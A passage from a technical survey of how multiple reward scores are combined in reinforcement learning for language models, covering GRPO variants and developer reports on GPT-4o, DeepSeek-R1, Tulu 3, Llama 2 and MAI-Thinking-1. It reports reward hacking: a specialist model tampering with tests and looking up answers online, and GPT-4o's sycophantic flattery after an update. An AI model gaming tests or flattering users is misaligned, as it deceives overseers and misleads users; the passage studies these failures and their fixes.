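The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on 500 GSM8K problems and, separately, on 500 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. Accuracy on held-out questions (500 from GSM8K and 300 from HotpotQA) was no better than with ordinary GRPO.

The design made it unlikely that the seven scores would show an effect. With binary correctness, the reward has a margin of 1.5, so a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Training used groups of two answers, in which GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage however large its lead is. The seven scores could therefore affect the update only when both answers were right or both were wrong.

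A corrected trial used groups of four but only 30 training steps and 100 test questions. The model trained with the full reward answered 19 correctly, and the one trained with ordinary GRPO answered 18. Removing any one of the seven scores from the reward gave between 18 and 20 correct answers. The trial had one seed and was far too small to detect a modest benefit.

Zhang and colleagues then left the policies alone and changed how they chose among finished answers. They collected one answer per question from each of four trained policies and gave every selection method the same four. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They also tested the methods on 30 further HotpotQA questions, with four answers from a single policy, after fixing their rule:

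| How the answer is chosen | GSM8K (500) | HotpotQA (300) | HotpotQA, final check (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority vote | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge alone | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Restricted rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

On HotpotQA, the restricted rule keeps the majority's answer by default. It switches to the judge's choice only if that choice appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the majority's answer does not. If neither appears, the rule can use a newly derived answer that appears there word for word.

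The rule beat the unrestricted judge by five questions out of 300 and, in the final check, by eight correct answers to three (p = 0.06 in both comparisons). In the final check, the rule kept the majority's answer 22 times, replaced it with the judge's choice four times, and replaced it with a new answer four times. It never replaced a right majority answer with a wrong one. Because half of the replacements did not come from the judge, the restriction on the judge cannot explain all of the improvement.

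The GSM8K gain is even weaker evidence about the effect of restricting a judge, because the rule for arithmetic never uses the judge's choice. The rule returns a newly derived and checked answer if there is one, and the majority's answer otherwise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that limiting what a judge may overrule works better than adding its scores to a reward, but they tested the limit only on choosing between finished answers and the summed reward only in training. The comparison therefore does not show that the same limit would have improved the trained policy.

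## What developers of large models have reported

Most of the experiments described so far trained models with at most 14 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models use the same kinds of reward, and a few have published which rewards they combined and what went wrong. Their reports are better evidence of what developers do than of what causes a failure, because a run at that scale is too expensive to repeat with one part changed and companies choose which problems to disclose.

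### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that responses are scored during training on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding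 sycophancy in check.

A new score can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary score has a weighted spread of 1.0, the other scores have a combined weighted spread of 0.7, and all are uncorrelated. The primary score then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.49), or 67%, of the reward's variance. Adding another uncorrelated score with a weighted spread of 0.9 reduces that share to 1/(1 + 0.49 + 0.81), or 43%. This example shows only that the explanation is plausible, because OpenAI gave no weights or spreads and did not say what its primary signal measures.

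The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI says each may have contributed to the problem. It calls this an early assessment and does not report a run that removed only the feedback signal. Testing changes one at a time is a weak safeguard for a weighted sum because each score's influence depends on all the others.

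OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small user trial went well, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than the testers' concerns. Such trials partly rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the trial partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to do.

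OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, promised changes to core training techniques and to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. The longer account focuses on the review process, where OpenAI planned to add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### DeepSeek-R1: plain sums in separate stages

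The *Nature* version of DeepSeek's report, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives results for each stage of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 alternated between supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning:

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Arena-Hard |
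|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on correctness and format | 77.9% | 1,444 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Supervised, on a small set of examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL with a language score added | 74.0% | 1,687 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Supervised, on a larger and broader set | 78.1% | 1,746 | 75.6 |
| R1 | RL with reward models added near the end | 79.8% | 2,029 | 92.3 |

Codeforces is a site for programming contests, and Arena-Hard is a set of user requests on which a language model judges the answers.

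A weighted sum can work without a safety margin. R1-Zero weighted correctness and format equally, which gives a margin of zero, but its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Format probably had little influence once nearly every answer used the right tags, because a score that no longer varies drops out of the advantage. This is an inference, since the published training curves show accuracy and length but not format.

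R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Guo and colleagues report that, for R1, they therefore added the share of words in the target language directly to the reward. If the format score is still in the sum and all three scores run from 0 to 1, the margin is now −1. In practice, most answers to a prompt are probably almost entirely in one language, so their language scores differ by much less than 1.

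The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this score on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same initial examples. Without the score, the model mixed languages more and more in its reasoning during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and coding got slightly worse. The developers accepted that loss because people find the output more readable.

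This is one of the few controlled comparisons in any developer's report, and it isolates the language score. It doesn't show that adding the score to the others caused the loss, because any rule that stops the model from switching languages would reduce accuracy somewhat if switching helps it reason about code. The large model may also respond differently from the small one.

The last stage appears to combine everything, because Guo and colleagues write its reward as

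reward = reasoning + general + language

But the rules and the reward models score different prompts, and safety prompts have their own reward model. Answers to the same prompt are therefore never scored for both helpfulness and correctness, so a helpfulness score cannot dominate the advantages on a mathematics problem.

Training on one kind of prompt can still damage performance on another, because all prompts update the same parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. Guo and colleagues used general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, and they warn that more steps with preference rewards may lead to reward hacking.

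The table is consistent with this caution, since reasoning did not get worse during the final stage and the Arena-Hard score rose by 17 points. But the stage also included 1,300 steps without preference rewards, so the table does not show the effect of the last 400 steps alone. Arena-Hard may also overstate the gain in helpfulness, because the reward and the test used similar judging instructions. The developers built the training data for their helpfulness model by having DeepSeek-V3 compare answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

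### Tulu 3: correctness with and without a reward model

*Tulu 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, reports the most direct test of adding a learned score to a correctness check. It compares a reward given only for correct answers to GSM8K problems with one that also adds a reward model's score. The developers used PPO with both rewards and repeated each with six strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

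*Tulu 3* reports better results on GSM8K when the reward was based on correctness alone than when the reward model's scores were added. Adding those scores also made results noisier, especially the average over all the benchmarks. The paper concludes, in a heading, that the reward model's scores should not be used.

Of the cases here, this comes closest to isolating the effect of summing rewards, because the two sets of runs differ only in the added score. Noise from that score is a more likely reason for the weaker results than simple priority inversion. A correct answer earned 10 points, so a wrong one could outscore it only if the reward model rated it more than 10 points higher. The comparison covers only one task, school mathematics, where a checker already measures nearly everything that matters. A reward model can add more on tasks where correctness is only part of a good answer.

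A general reward model was still useful as the starting point for PPO's value model, and *Tulu 3* got its best results this way. The reward model's training on answer quality helped the value model estimate the baseline without changing which answers earned the highest reward.

The final reward had one auxiliary term, a penalty of 10 points for any answer that did not finish within the length limit. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training on checkable prompts had these effects:

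| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Average of six safety tests | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 |

Safety, which was not in the reward, fell by 1.7 points. Some other runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse elsewhere, so the developers chose a checkpoint partly on overall performance. Leaving a score out of the sum keeps it from outweighing correctness, but then nothing in the reward protects the quality it measured.

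### Llama 2: switching between two scores

Developers were already looking for alternatives to a sum before rewards for checkable answers became common. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes RLHF with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1. Every answer gets only one of the two scores:

- It gets the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe response, or if the safety score is below 0.15.
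- Otherwise it gets the helpfulness score.

The developers then reverse the S-shaped function that had squeezed the chosen score between 0 and 1, standardise the result, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They say standardising makes training more stable and balances the reward against that penalty. Because they standardise after choosing between the safety and helpfulness scores, this step does not put the two on a common scale.

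On a tagged prompt, no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe answer. On other prompts, the protection depends on the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. If the 55% carries over to untagged prompts, the helpfulness model alone would determine the reward for nearly half of the unsafe answers there.

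The switch can even produce a priority inversion. Suppose that, on an untagged prompt, one answer has a safety score of 0.14 and another is safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.05. The rule gives the unsafe answer a reward of 0.14 and the safe one 0.05, and the later steps preserve that order. To rule this out, every answer below the safety threshold would have to receive a lower reward than every answer above it.

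*Llama 2* presents the rule as a design choice and does not compare it with a weighted sum, so it shows that Meta wanted safety to take precedence but not how much the rule helped.

### MAI-Thinking-1: a sum for reasoning and gates for safety

Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 gives a more recent and much more detailed account. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft separately trained three specialist models, one for science and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into a single model.

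All three specialists share a plain weighted sum:

reward = task score + 0.5 × language score − 0.25 × length score

The task score depends on the specialist. The language score starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for each non-English word in the model's reasoning, down to a minimum of 0. The length score is the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the success rate on that problem. This makes the length penalty weaker on hard problems, as in *Apriel-Reasoner*.

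When a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this sum scores every right answer above every wrong one. Microsoft AI trains only on problems with a success rate between 10% and 80%, so the length term can subtract at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which leaves a margin of 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

The filter on success rates also makes it harder for the other scores to reverse an update. When 80% of answers are right, a right answer's correctness score is 0.2 above the group's mean. If lengths are equal, its advantage turns negative only when it has over 80 more non-English words than the group's average. Microsoft AI samples 128 answers per problem, so without the filter a group could have 127 right answers and one wrong one, and about three extra non-English words would then be enough. The filter also removes tied groups.

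DeepSeek and Microsoft both score language consistency, but the size of the penalty depends on the formula as well as the weight. If 10,000 words of English reasoning include 100 foreign words, the foreign words lower the reward by 0.01 under DeepSeek's formula, which has a weight of 1, and by 0.25, or 25 times as much, under Microsoft's, which has a weight of 0.5.

Microsoft AI also used the score because foreign words tended to appear when the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them assigned different probabilities to the same tokens. These mismatches eventually destabilised training. Microsoft AI found that excluding very improbable tokens during sampling was similarly effective against stray foreign words, so a change elsewhere in training can sometimes replace an auxiliary score.

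The length term's weight stayed at 0.25 while the maximum length grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the penalty for each extra token shrank at every stage. The developers removed the term, as planned, when they raised the limit to 128,000.

Microsoft found that the software-engineering specialist cheated by looking up the original fix online, searching the project's history for it, or tampering with the tests. A language model monitored the specialist's attempts, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. The developers restricted internet access, deleted later changes from the project history, and restored the test files before grading. No choice of weights would have prevented the cheating, because the correctness score itself was wrong.

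### Where Microsoft stopped adding

For helpfulness and safety, Microsoft AI rejects a simple sum for two reasons. The scores come on different scales, so the one with the largest magnitude (strictly, the largest spread within a group) would dominate regardless of its importance. And some requirements are not negotiable, because good writing does not make an unsafe answer acceptable. The developers chose conditional rules that avoid having to put all the scores on a common scale:

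| Goal | Main score | How the other scores count |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Programs and an LLM judge check each constraint | A reward model for general quality counts only when all answers in the group tie on the constraints |
| Safety | A judge checks compliance with policy | A violation earns the minimum reward; otherwise a weighted mixture applies |
| Style | Checkable requirements and safety | Style judges count only once these are satisfied |
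| Honesty | A judge puts each answer into one of five categories | Each category has its own fixed reward |

An audit motivated the rule for safety. The reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the answers that violated policy. A separate safety rating, also on a graded scale, had a correlation of only 0.29 with the yes-or-no judgment on compliance. Microsoft AI concludes that a weighted average can stay positive for an unsafe answer. The audit is good evidence that the reward model does not detect violations, but it measured only scores, so it does not show how much worse a model would have become if trained on the weighted sum.

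A gate on policy compliance alone would reward a model for refusing everything, since a refusal rarely breaks the policy. The developers therefore also score engagement by comparing how much the answer helps with how much it should help, which penalises needless refusals. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects within the same reward, combined according to the severity of the potential harm. So once an answer has passed the gate, a weighted mixture still sets the trade-off between useful answers and needless refusals.

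Under the rule for following instructions, the reward model has little effect unless ties are common. Even if the policy satisfies a single constraint 99% of the time, all 128 answers in a group satisfy it only 28% of the time. Exact ties are rarer still when there are several constraints or when a judge's verdicts are averaged over repeated passes. If the filter on success rates counts a satisfied constraint as a success, it would also discard the groups in which every answer ties by satisfying the constraint, so the reward model would matter even less often.

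The honesty reward is called a weighted sum in the report but works more like a price list. Confident correct answers earn the most and confident wrong ones lose the most. Declining to answer is neutral, and a hesitant correct answer earns less than a confident one. Each answer falls into exactly one category, so an answer cannot make up for being wrong by collecting points elsewhere. The prices still decide when the model should guess. If a confident correct answer earned 1, a confident wrong one cost 2 and declining earned 0, a confident guess would pay only when it was right more than two thirds of the time. (These three values are invented for illustration.)

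Microsoft AI made two smaller choices to deal with the judges' weaknesses. Rubrics graded by AI tended to make answers longer and more elaborately styled, so the developers penalise answers that are longer or shorter than a range set in advance for each kind of request. The lower limit prevents the policy from avoiding the penalty with very short answers. The style judges use only three grades, for major, minor or no problems, which Microsoft AI reports worked better than finer grades and were harder to exploit.

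### Separate training does not remove the conflict

Training three specialists kept most of these scores from being combined in one reward, although Microsoft AI's stated reason was that teams could work in parallel. The developers then trained a single model on the specialists' answers. Science and coding supplied 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because reasoning is long. Helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples and 2% of the tokens. Microsoft AI found that the number of examples mattered for the balance and that the uneven share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety.

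This step also let the developers discard the specialists' bad habits before passing them on. They kept only correct answers from the science and software specialists. For the third specialist, they used judges and filters to select answers that were correct, well styled and free of known defects. A filter can reject any answer that fails one of these criteria, whereas a weighted sum trades them off in every update.

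The final stage returned to reinforcement learning, mainly to improve safety and style and reduce needless refusals. The developers found that reasoning on complex tasks gradually got worse unless they kept some science and coding problems in the mix and allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens. Programming performance had similarly declined in DeepSeek's run with the helpfulness model. In both cases, accuracy could fall without another score outweighing correctness on the same prompt. Developers who separate their objectives still have to decide how much training each one gets, and that choice can trade accuracy for other qualities much as a reward weight does.

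## Normalising each score separately

If the score with the largest weighted spread dominates the update, an obvious remedy is to give every score the same spread before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known version, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, which NVIDIA researchers developed and presented at ICML 2026. MO-GRPO had already divided each score by its own standard deviation, but Liu and colleagues start from a different criticism of GRPO.

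### How GDPO computes an advantage

The complaint is that GRPO can give identical advantages to groups that differ. Suppose each prompt gets two answers, and each answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format:

| Points earned by the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages, before the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
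| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GRPO treats an answer that is right and well formatted the same as one that has only a single point more than its rival. GDPO gives it twice the advantage. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each score, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the score's weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

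The sums in every group already average zero, so in the third step only the division matters. It divides all advantages in the batch by the same number, which stops them growing as developers add more scores. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

The first two steps still produce a weighted sum. With σ as a score's standard deviation in the group,

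advantage = (w₁/σ₁) × (s₁ − mean₁) + (w₂/σ₂) × (s₂ − mean₂) + …

GDPO effectively replaces each weight w with w/σ, recalculated for every group, so the weights regain some effect in tied groups. In the earlier group of four wrong answers with nearly equal judge scores, GRPO's largest advantages were ±1.41 at any judge weight. GDPO's are ±0.14 at a weight of 0.1 and ±0.014 at 0.01, before the batch step. But the judge also contributes ±0.14 in groups that mix right and wrong answers, where the same small lead in judge score added only 0.004 under GRPO.

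GRPO gives answers with equal totals the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that separate normalisation generally gives them different advantages. However, separate normalisation still ties answers whose totals are equal under the new weights. The plain-language summary of *GDPO* criticises GRPO using the example of an accurate but verbose answer and a brief but wrong one. In a group of just those two answers, GDPO with equal weights also gives both an advantage of zero.

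An example in the paper fails for the same reason. Three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one measure and 0, 0, 1 on another. The two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so at equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages.

Liu and colleagues also count how many distinct advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more. Similarly, *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards a model for correctness and for generating several tokens at once, found that normalising the two scores separately left far fewer pairs of answers with nearly equal advantages. But a score made of random numbers would also increase the variety of advantages, so a higher count is weak evidence that the policy learns the right thing.

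### What the GDPO experiments found

The tool-calling experiment is the best evidence in the paper because every figure averages five training runs. The policy earned up to 1 point for format and between −3 and 3 for calling the right tools with the right arguments. The results are for the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
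|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The policy learned format with the division but not without it. Both versions of GRPO rank a group's answers identically, so the difference must come from the size of the updates. When a group's answers tie on correctness, the division enlarges the format updates to full size, which probably explains how the policy learned format. The same amplification destroyed the policy in the Dark Room experiments.

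In mathematics, the policy earned 1 point for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The last column averages the five benchmarks in the paper:

| Model | Training | AIME-24 accuracy | AIME-24 answers over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% | 51.7% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% | 51.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
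| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 63.7% | 71.3% | 71.8% |
| | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% | 70.6% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% | 70.9% |

GDPO beat GRPO on AIME-24 with all three models, but all three still scored below their original accuracy. Averaged over the five benchmarks, GDPO led by 3.2 points with the smallest model and by less than one point with each of the others. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

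When the reward combined tests passed and length, GDPO passed an average of 63.4% of test cases across four programming benchmarks, compared with 60.9% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues then added a third score for code that runs without errors. GDPO still produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers than GRPO, but its lead in tests passed shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 0.1 (62.0% against 61.9%). This is the expected result if each new score, once normalised, takes a full share of the update.

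### Their advice on weights

Liu and colleagues warn that weights don't set priorities reliably when one score is much easier to earn than another. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the length limit, under either algorithm. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that number.

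The GDPO paper recommends counting the easy score only when the hard one reaches a threshold. Requiring a correct answer for the length reward raised accuracy on AIME-24 from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. The untrained model scored 55.4%. Lowering the length weight now had a steady effect, but more answers exceeded the length limit (12.3% with GDPO and 29.2% with GRPO). Without the condition, GDPO had not improved on the untrained model's accuracy, so the condition mattered at least as much as the normalisation.

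### Equal spread is not priority

Separate normalisation can create an inversion that the plain sum didn't have. Suppose a group of eight has four right and four wrong answers, and correctness and a judge both have a weight of 1. The judge gives every answer 0.50 except for one wrong answer, which gets 0.52:

| Answers | Correct | Judge | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
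| Four right | 1 | 0.50 | +1.00 | +0.62 |
| Three wrong | 0 | 0.50 | −1.01 | −1.38 |
| One wrong | 0 | 0.52 | −0.97 | +1.65 |

The judge's standard deviation is 0.0066, so after dividing by it, the favoured answer's lead of 0.02 gives it a normalised score of 2.65, while the rest get −0.38. Correctness contributes only +1 or −1. The favoured answer is wrong, but it gets the largest advantage in the group because of a difference that might vanish if the judge graded again. *SAW* gives a similar example, in which GDPO enlarges random differences of 0.05 to 1.41 and reverses the order of two answers.

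Low enough auxiliary weights do prevent this. In a group of n answers, a normalised score can differ by at most √(2n) between two answers, while normalised correctness differs by at least 2 between a right answer and a wrong one. Every right answer therefore outranks every wrong one if the auxiliary weights add up to less than √(2/n) times the correctness weight. This limit is half the correctness weight for 8 answers and about a third for 16. It holds even for a reward model with unbounded scores, whereas no weight is safe for such a model in a plain sum.

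The GDPO mathematics runs used equal weights and 16 answers per group, so they were outside this limit. If a group has eight right answers and one of them is the only answer over 4,000 tokens, normalising turns that answer's length score into −3.87, for a total of 1 − 3.87 = −2.87. Every wrong answer gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. The long right answer would have tied with the wrong ones under GRPO, but GDPO ranks it below all of them.

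This probably explains why GDPO enforced the length limit so strictly. The same arithmetic can help correctness, because a single right answer among sixteen gets a normalised score of +3.87. GDPO pushes hardest on whatever is rare in a group, whether that is success at the task or a breach of a minor rule.

### Verma's failed runs

Verma tried a closely related method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, on the search agent four times. The book describes it as Verma's own method, distinct from NVIDIA's, but like NVIDIA's it normalises each of the agent's five scores within the group before combining them. None of the four versions improved on the gated sum. The first failed and the second was unstable, and the book reports no measured score for either. The third ran out of memory near step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

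Verma argues that normalising F1, grounding and cost separately produces gradients that partly cancel, because the three scores move together in this task. This can't be the whole explanation, since normalised scores that rise together reinforce each other. Their gradients would cancel only if the scores conflicted, for example if better answers needed more searches and the cost term penalised them. Verma also mentions dilution, which is a simpler explanation. With five uncorrelated scores at equal weights, F1 would account for only a fifth of the variance in the advantages.

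Two of the four runs provide little evidence about the idea, because one was not measured and another had a memory failure, yet the book calls the four a clean negative result. It does identify a useful warning sign in them, which is that the number of steps the agent took per question jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell.

### Comparisons by other groups

Several papers that propose rival methods also tested GDPO. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for correctness and length, and separately for correctness and few tool calls. Hu and colleagues used seven scores for code. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, trained on mathematics with a length limit and on tool use with a format score. All the figures are average accuracies:

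| Comparison | Task and model size | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Mathematics, 8B | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| | Tool use, 8B | 87.7% | 86.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | Code, 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| *SAW* | Tool use, 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| | Tool use, 3B | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 4B | 39.0% | 13.4% |
| | Mathematics, 8B | 46.3% | 14.7% |
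| | Tool use, 3B | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| | Tool use, 7B | 58.4% | 60.1% |

Apart from the two collapses, the differences are small and favour neither method consistently. In the mathematics runs by Yuan and colleagues, both methods ended below the untrained model's 53.4%, and GDPO also kept fewer answers within the length limit (77.6%, against 81.2%). Researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's method carefully, and this applies equally to these tests of GDPO and NVIDIA's tests of GRPO.

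In the runs that collapsed, GDPO's answers nearly always met the length limit, but accuracy fell below the untrained models' 25.8% and 33.3%. Jiang and colleagues also tested separate normalisation without the batch step, and accuracy reached 38.8% and 45.4%, close to the plain sum's. So the batch step, which Liu and colleagues had added for stability, seems to have caused the collapses.

One possible reason is that the batch step enlarges updates when the scores within most groups are identical. If scores differ in only a tenth of the groups, the batch's standard deviation is small, and dividing by it roughly triples the advantages in those groups. Liu and colleagues resampled prompts in their mathematics runs to avoid groups with identical scores, which would have hidden this problem.

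### DVAO and CorrGRPO change only the divisor

DVAO is short for Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization. It normalises each score as GDPO does, then multiplies the result by the score's weighted spread. Jiang and colleagues assume that a score with high variance carries a strong learning signal and one with low variance is mostly noise. With z for a normalised score, the formula is

advantage = (w₁σ₁z₁ + w₂σ₂z₂ + …) ÷ (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + …)

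But σz is the score minus its mean, so the numerator is the ordinary weighted sum minus its mean. DVAO therefore ranks a group's answers exactly as GRPO does and produces the same inversions within the group.

DVAO's divisor is at least as large as GRPO's, and the gap grows when scores conflict. For two scores with equal weighted spreads, DVAO's advantages are 71% the size of GRPO's when the scores are uncorrelated and 50% when their correlation is −0.5. In a tied group where only the judge's scores vary, the two divisors are equal, so the judge's weight still cancels out of the advantages.

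DVAO reached 42.2% on mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model and 47.5% with the 8-billion one, compared with 39.0% and 46.3% for the plain sum. Nearly all answers met the length limit. GRPO on correctness alone reached 39.9% and 52.6%, so the length term still lowered the larger model's result by about five points. DVAO ranks answers within each group the same way GRPO does, so any real gain must come from giving less influence to groups in which the scores conflict.

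CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' method, also keeps the numerator but divides it by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between scores, including each score's correlation with itself, which is 1. They assume that updates should depend on how the scores relate, regardless of their scales.

The formula helps in tied groups because a score that doesn't vary drops out of the divisor. If only the judge's scores vary, the divisor is 1. A lead of 0.02 in a judge's score with a weight of 0.1 stays at 0.002, as it would without division.

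It can also fail when two scores are perfectly opposed in a group. Their correlations then add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, which leaves only the small safety constant in the divisor. With weights of 1.0 on correctness and 0.3 on brevity, a group of long right answers and brief wrong ones would get enormous advantages. This is unlikely with seven scores that mostly rise together, but quite possible with two binary scores and a small group.

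CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points at four model sizes, averaged over four coding benchmarks. The largest gain was on LeetCode problems, where the 7-billion-parameter model went from 15.8% to 24.1%. Agents trained to finish tasks while resisting malicious instructions also did better with CorrGRPO on most measures, though the 8-billion-parameter model's combined score on the main test fell from 80.3% to 79.6%.

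### Weights that follow the stage of learning

Lu, Wang and colleagues observe in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) that, under fixed weights, training keeps updating the policy on scores it has already mastered. They propose two ways of adjusting the reward during training.

One of them multiplies all rewards by a common factor, which is larger when the latest policy extends the Pareto front. This factor cancels under standard GRPO, so the accuracy changes that Lu and colleagues report for GRPO (+1.8, −0.7 and +0.3 points for three sets of weights) may show how much such results vary by chance. The factor does affect REINFORCE and RLOO, the other two algorithms they tested.

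Their second way compares the gradients of the individual scores and raises the weights of those that agree with the overall direction. When *SAW* tested it, each training step took about 2.6 to 2.9 times as long. SAW, which stands for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, adds under 3%. It sets each weight in proportion to

standard deviation of the score ÷ mean of the score

over the whole batch. For a binary score that a share p of answers earn, this ratio is √((1 − p)/p). It is 4.4 when 5% of answers are correct and 0.23 when 95% are well formatted, although both scores have the same standard deviation. SAW would give correctness 95% of the weight, which is sensible if most of what remains to be learned is correctness.

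But the ratio doesn't distinguish a hard skill from an arbitrary one. A bonus given at random to 5% of answers would get the same weight as correctness. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. A judge whose grades average 8 with a standard deviation of 1 has a ratio of 0.125, but subtracting 7 from every grade raises it to 1. *SAW* acknowledges this dependence.

A score can also stop varying before the policy performs well on it. In the tool-calling run, SAW moved weight to format once correctness had levelled off, though accuracy on the benchmark was still only about a third. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% and GDPO's from 33.8% to 34.0%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it gained 0.1 points over GRPO and 1.0 over GDPO. The accuracies are averages over four evaluations of each model, so they don't show how much the results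 would change if the training were repeated.

*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats variance in the opposite way when setting weights. Every four steps, it multiplies each score's weight by exp(3Q), where Q is how much the score's average has risen, after subtracting a penalty for its standard deviation. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. This shifts weight from scores that become more erratic to scores that rise steadily.

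This suits a policy that is really improving, but a judge's score also rises steadily when the policy has learned to exploit the judge. The experiments rewarded answers to everyday requests on eight qualities, all graded by DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.0 with SPARD and 48.5 with fixed equal weights, while Qwen3-8B scored 63.7 with SPARD and 62.2 with equal weights. SPARD also changed how much each kind of prompt counted, so the gain isn't due to the score weights alone.

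### When variance means something is left to learn

The schemes use the same statistic to support different decisions:

| Scheme | What it does with spread | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | divides it out of every score | differences in spread are mostly differences in scale |
| DVAO | restores it as a weight | high spread is signal, low spread is noise |
| CorrGRPO | removes it from the divisor only | scale should not set the size of updates |
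| SAW | raises weights with spread relative to the mean | high relative spread means more to learn |
| SPARD | subtracts it from measured progress | high spread is uncertainty |

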